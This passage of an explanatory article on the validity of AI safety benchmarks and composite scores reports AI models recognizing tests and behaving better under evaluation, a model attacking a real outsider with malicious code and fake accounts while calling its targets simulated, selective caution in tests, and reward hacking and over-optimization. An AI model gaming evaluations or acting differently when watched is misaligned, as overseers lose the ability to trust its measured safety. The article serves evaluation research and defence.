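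The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software rather than to changes in what users asked.

The outcome in this study is also still a proxy. The same type of automated grader labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so a forecast can look accurate when the grader makes the same mistakes in both places. A random human audit would help. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a method called *prediction-powered inference*, which adds the average correction from a small audited sample to the grader's overall rate. If the grader flags 0.6% of all conversations, but flags 0.7% of an audited sample in which people find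 only 0.3% to be harmful, the corrected estimate is

0.6% + (0.3% − 0.7%) = 0.2%

Even an accurate count of bad replies would not show how many people were harmed. A simulation of a million conversations would also probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can run the same simulation on public ones, such as WildChat. Predicted rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44 on average with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat forecasts were much less accurate, but they still gave useful information about which kinds of misbehaviour were common.

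### Models that recognize a test

In the same study, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and had it judge whether each came from an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for particular file names often made the tests recognizable.

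Recognizing a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted and acting on it. In tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In simulated deployments, every measure of recognition was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use.

If recognition does change behaviour, it affects the score in a simple way. Let p be a model's failure rate when it doesn't recognize a test, p′ its failure rate when it does, and q the share of test prompts that it recognizes. Then

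observed failure rate = (1 − q)p + qp′

Suppose two models both fail 5% of the time in real use and never fail when they recognize a test. One recognizes 20% of the test prompts and the other 90%. Their test failure rates are then 4% and 0.5%, so the second looks eight times as safe. Averaging more such tests would not correct this error, because the tests share it. If all models recognized tests equally often and reacted in the same way, the composite would rank them correctly but still understate their failure rates in real use.

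Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people unconnected to the tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. The model's reasoning described its targets as simulated.

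In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the episode in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during the long task, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real outsider. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

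A benchmark that asks models to judge whether an action is harmful may poorly predict what they do in a long task. This is a problem for any composite that includes such questions. About two thirds of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed use only isolated, single-turn exchanges.

Models can recognize the simulation, a weakness it shares with other tests. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognized the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models, but it also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 also said this when the people involved were real.

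More realistic tests may help, depending on how the model recognises that it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a distinction between recognition caused by unrealistic surroundings and recognition caused by the task itself. Its method runs the model inside the real software that customers use, which should reduce the first kind. However, a request to help with an obvious crime may look like a test wherever it appears.

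### Looking for improbable answers

An evaluator can also look for signs of altered behaviour in the pattern of a model's answers. Suppose a model of a certain strictness would be expected to refuse a blunt request 90% of the time and a disguised one 20% of the time. It would refuse only the blunt request with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and only the disguised one with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Both patterns give a score of one out of two, but the second is suspicious. *Person-fit* statistics apply this idea to a whole test by measuring how improbable a model's answers are given its estimated ability.

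Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the method by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every prompt, and others only for their weakest category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of normal models, person-fit caught 90% to 97% of the selective cases but only 35% of the uniform ones, because a model that is stricter throughout looks like an ordinary strict model. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier ability estimate raised detection to 94% to 97% for every type.

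All these models changed their behaviour because a prompt told them to, so the experiments don't show that the method would catch a model that had learned to evade it. If only one model in 100 is selectively cautious, and the check catches 90% of such models but also wrongly flags 10% of the others, about 92% of the flags will be false alarms. Passing the check doesn't establish criterion validity either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that their short tests reproduce the full benchmarks' scores, which doesn't show that the benchmarks predict safety in deployment.

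### Did any composite single out the models in the 2026 incidents?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a published composite separated the models involved in the 2026 agent incidents from other models. Existing composites may do this poorly, because HELM Safety has no agent tasks and only one of the six tests in the Risk Index examines a model working as an agent.

The incidents would provide little data. If two of twelve models were involved, a composite would have a 1 in 66 chance of ranking those two last by luck. With one model involved, the chance would be 1 in 12. The models also had unequal opportunities to cause an incident, since only a model given a difficult hacking task and an internet connection could have attacked anyone in this way. An institute that switches off a model's cybersecurity filters for testing is also running a different system from the one a composite scored.

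Simulated attack rates would be a better basis for comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight recent models through 100 simulated scenarios in which each model could attack outsiders. Researchers could correlate those attack rates with the models' composite scores, but with only eight models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant. Even a strong correlation would show only that one test predicts another, and it could arise because the models recognize both as tests.

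## What happens when developers train or select on the composite?

A correlation between a composite and its target describes the models that existed when it was measured. Developers can then use the composite to *select*, by building several candidate models and releasing the one with the best score, or to *intervene*, by changing a model to raise its score. Selection usually improves the target somewhat, but intervention can raise the score without improving the target.

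### Selecting a model and changing one

Consider again the composite of five proxies, each with a weight of 0.6 on the target and 0.53 on a shared nuisance factor, which correlates with the target at 0.71. If the composite C and the target T are jointly normal, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average, a model that scores 2 on the composite has an expected target value of

E[T | C = 2] = 0.71 × 2 = 1.42

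The 95% interval around this estimate runs from about 0.04 to 2.80. The model is very probably safer than average, but its score probably overstates the difference. A developer who tests 100 candidates and keeps the best will on average get a model 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the composite and 1.8 above it on the target, but also 1.6 above it on the nuisance factor.

Now suppose the developer trains a model on prompts that resemble the tests. The model becomes warier of alarming words, which is the nuisance factor here, but no safer in real use. If the nuisance factor rises by one standard deviation, each proxy rises by 0.53, and so does their mean. The mean has a standard deviation of 0.844, so the composite rises by

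0.53 / 0.844 = 0.63

standard deviations while the target stays the same. Training that raised the target by one standard deviation would have lifted the composite by 0.6 / 0.844 = 0.71. The two gains are so similar that the score can't show which kind of training took place. An evaluator who applied the selection formula to the gain of 0.63 would wrongly infer an improvement of 0.45 in the target.

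If every developer raised the nuisance factor by the same amount, all the scores would be inflated but the ranking would not change. If half of them raised it by two standard deviations and the others did nothing, the composite's correlation with the target would fall from 0.71 to 0.60.

Selection tolerates error this well only if large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors do little damage. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the highest scores. For example, suppose one of the 100 candidates saw the test answers during training, which added five standard deviations to its score. It will nearly always be selected, although its expected safety is only about average.

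### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

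The shortfall from 2 to 1.42 is *regressional* Goodhart. Anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests correcting for the effect with Bayes' rule, as the formula above does. The correction gives a more accurate forecast for the top-scoring model, but it doesn't change which model ranks first unless some scores are noisier than others.

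*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Among ordinary chatbots, a higher refusal rate on harmful requests may go with better judgement, but a program that refuses every request achieves the highest possible rate without any judgement.

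*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, their marks on two tests may rise while the correlation between the tests falls, because pupils no longer differ much in the skills that affected both marks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a chatbot equivalent. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automated scorer may learn to favour length, and a chatbot that optimizes the score then writes longer answers that are no better.

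*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from the evaluator's. Manheim and Garrabrant name one form after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A developer who raises the nuisance factor to improve a published score does something similar. The developer could also submit only the versions that happened to score well, without changing its models.

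A model might also manipulate the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its experiments probably did not capture this because the models were too weak, and warns that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Models in 2026 can often recognize a test, which is one of the abilities they would need to manipulate the score.

### When the composite leaves something out

Optimizing a composite that omits something people value can do harm, even if every component measures its part of the target perfectly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this for a simplified world. A person cares about several attributes but can give an AI system a goal that refers to only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The system then optimizes that goal as far as it can.

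If the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its goal ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could move resources from an omitted attribute to one the goal includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The table shows one way the attributes could change if the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement and no attribute can fall below zero.

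| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Goal given to the system | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The goal rises throughout. The total value rises at first but ends below where it started, so someone who checked halfway through would conclude that the goal was working.

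The main theorem is stronger. For any incomplete goal, however the system optimizes it, the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. The first is, roughly, that any big enough change to the world, in any direction, is impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The example doesn't meet the second condition because diversity and well-being can't go below zero, so its loss is limited.

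How far the theorem applies to a safety composite depends on whether improving the measured attributes worsens the omitted ones. A composite made only of tests with harmful requests omits usefulness, which declines as a model becomes stricter. Other attributes may not conflict, since teaching a model to recognize requests for poison recipes need not make it less honest. The theorem also assumes that optimization continues to its limit, while developers usually stop earlier.

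Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system could hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the goal is a real gain. Or the person could keep revising the goal to cover the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. Under some further assumptions, including that the system wastes nothing, small steps toward the revised goals always help. This result supports replacing a composite's components as priorities change. But the person has to know how much every attribute currently matters, including those outside the goal, and AI safety evaluators rarely know this.

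### Do several reward models resist optimization better than one?

Chatbot developers often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of replies, so that it can predict which reply people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. *Over-optimization* occurs when the score keeps rising but the real quality of the replies falls. An ensemble of reward models combines several scores for the same reply, so it resembles a composite of several proxies for one target.

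In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, a design they borrowed from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This let them measure true quality, as the gold model defines it, at every stage. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate disagreement between people.

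When the chatbot wrote up to 12,500 replies to a prompt and kept the one with the highest score, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% with mislabelled data. With mislabelled data, averaging the five scores still led to over-optimization, but using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevented it.

Over-optimization was harder to control when the chatbot was trained on the scores than when the scores were used only to choose among its replies. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality. The design also favoured ensembles because the gold model supplied the training labels, which could therefore contain random mistakes but not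 a systematic human bias for all five reward models to learn.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data but often disagreed about the replies that optimization produced.

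In a Reddit summarization task, a larger reward model compared each selected summary with one from the original model. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. More independent errors therefore gave more protection, although the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data and may have overrated the summaries from all three methods.

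Some faults persisted in every ensemble. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of replies were lists. After training, the share rose to about half, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy made them lose numerical details. All the reward models scored these changes as improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization can push replies so far from the training data that every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

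Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect these results to the formula for the variance of a mean. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 1.7. In one audit of real reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores, including any disagreement between them, can't reveal an error that all the judges share.

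There is an upper bound on how much an ensemble is likely to overrate the best-scoring of K candidates. If extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the bound grows with √(ln K), so testing 1,000 candidates instead of 10 raises it by about 73%. In a small experiment on school mathematics problems, a weak model wrote 32 answers to each problem. Using five judges instead of one to select an answer raised the share of problems with a correct selection by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced the overrating. No more complicated rule for combining the judges' scores clearly beat the plain mean. But the mean selected a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, while at least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37%.

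### When the easier reward wins

The reward models in an ensemble are all meant to measure the same thing, whereas HELM Safety combines scores for different things, such as refusing to help with crimes and avoiding stereotypes. Optimizing a composite like this can fail even when every component score is accurate.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for answering mathematics problems correctly and for keeping their answers short. If each property earns one point, a guess that is always short but never correct earns 1 point, while a full solution that is correct 90% of the time but never short earns 0.9 on average. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of a common training method, the model will converge on the guess even if it is initially more likely to give the full solution. The result holds for any rule for combining the two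 rewards that treats them alike, such as taking their mean, provided the less important reward is easier to earn.

Lowering the weight on brevity delayed this collapse in their experiments but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. This may be because, in the example, any weight below 0.9 would favour the full solution, but on a problem the model solves only 10% of the time, the weight would have to be below 0.1. Standardizing the rewards didn't prevent the collapse either.

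Their remedy is to reward brevity only when the answer is correct, so a wrong guess earns nothing. A four-billion-parameter model trained under this rule solved 58.1% of problems at least once in four tries, compared with 22.0% under the plain sum. Its answers were also 44% shorter than when it was trained for correctness alone. A safety composite with minimum standards for severe hazards would work similarly.

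Three other papers from 2026 describe the same problem. In *What Broke & Why*, an agent was trained on a weighted sum of five rewards, for correctness, grounding, cost, redundancy and valid actions. From about step 1,302, its total reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that when a judge marks replies against a weighted checklist, a reply can miss a critical item and make up the points on easier ones. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* attributes the failure to fixed weighted sums, which can steer training towards the easier rewards even when every reward is meaningful.

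### Staying where the correlation holds

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking in terms of a correlation that breaks down under optimization. They start from a *base policy*, the kind of behaviour a designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does.

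In one simulation, a few self-driving cars influence traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed learn to block the slip roads onto a motorway, which keeps traffic on the motorway moving fast but stops the drivers behind them from ever joining it.

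Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true gain from optimizing a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from the base policy, and it grows quickly when the system often reaches situations that used to be rare. The limit applies only if the system never enters a situation that was impossible under the base policy.

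Suppose r is 0.71 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.42. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.58, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose reducing the proxy reward during training by a penalty based on χ². Chatbot developers already penalise drift from the original model, but their penalty usually compares only individual choices. The proposed penalty can also compare the situations a system reaches. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time changes each choice only a little but takes patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

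The table shows the true reward in four of their experiments, where higher is better. Figures for traffic and diabetes are in thousands.

| Experiment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes treatment | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
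| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, all four systems did much worse than the base policy. The χ² penalty prevented this, although in the pandemic simulation it achieved only about a ninth of the possible improvement. The figures somewhat overstate the benefit in practice, because they use the best strength for each penalty, which a developer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess. However, the χ² penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths.

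For a safety composite, the base policy corresponds to the set of models used to measure the composite's correlation with harm. A higher score is better evidence when the new model behaves much like those models, and a large change in training methods is a reason to measure the correlation again. Using the formula requires outcome data to estimate r.

### Defences for a safety composite

A publisher can withhold part of the evaluation from developers, but what this detects depends on which part it withholds. For the five-proxy composite from earlier, the table shows how each score would change, in standard deviations of that score.

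| What training did | Public composite | Hidden prompts of the same kind | Held-out test with a different nuisance factor | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized the public prompts | Rises | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raised the shared nuisance factor by 1 | +0.63 | +0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Raised the target by 1 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +1 |

Hidden prompts expose memorization well. If a model passes 95% of 1,000 public prompts and 80% of 1,000 hidden ones of equal difficulty, the 15-point gap is about ten times its standard error. But a model that has learned to respond more cautiously to alarming words will also do better on hidden prompts that contain them. Only the held-out test with a different nuisance factor distinguishes the second row from the third.

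AILuminate already uses this defence for a safety score, since its official test uses private prompts. To show that the defence works, researchers would need to compare public and private results for models whose developers had trained on the public prompts. Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer submits 20 equally safe versions of a model and each result has a standard error of one percentage point, the best result will be nearly two points too high on average.

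A publisher can hold back the judge instead of the prompts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models on medical and scientific questions with one automated judge and evaluates them with a separate panel. The judge and the panel use the same prompts, checklists and weights, so any gap between their scores comes from the judging. The panel is a stronger reference, but it can still be wrong, and held-out judges can disagree with each other. Afrin and Shihab found that the rankings of two held-out judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 for answers to mathematics problems but −0.21 for replies to open-ended prompts.

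Rotating the test items makes it harder to prepare for any one of them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies this idea during training. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the method drops a random subset of a checklist's criteria at every step, so the model never optimizes the same checklist twice. *Rubric Dropout* measures success by whether the training judge's scores diverge from those of a stronger judge from another model family. But varying the criteria can't remove a weakness they all share, as when every criterion rewards wariness. *RubricArmor* therefore repairs faulty checklists before training begins. Rotating a public benchmark would also make scores from different years harder to compare, unless some items stayed the same.

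Combining proxies whose errors have different sources is the defence with the best experimental support. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, but they tested helpfulness and summarization, so applying the result to safety composites is an extrapolation. A panel of language models may not be varied enough, since nearly all the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes made the same mistake. Answer keys, computer logs and human specialists should be more independent, though this too is inferred rather than tested.

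The case for reporting component scores alongside the total also rests mainly on argument. *What Broke & Why* could show the collapse because it tracked accuracy separately from the total reward. HELM Safety publishes its component scores, so readers could notice if the mean rose while resistance to harmful requests fell. But publishing component scores won't change a developer's incentives if buyers look only at the total. It also can't expose a nuisance factor that raises every score equally.
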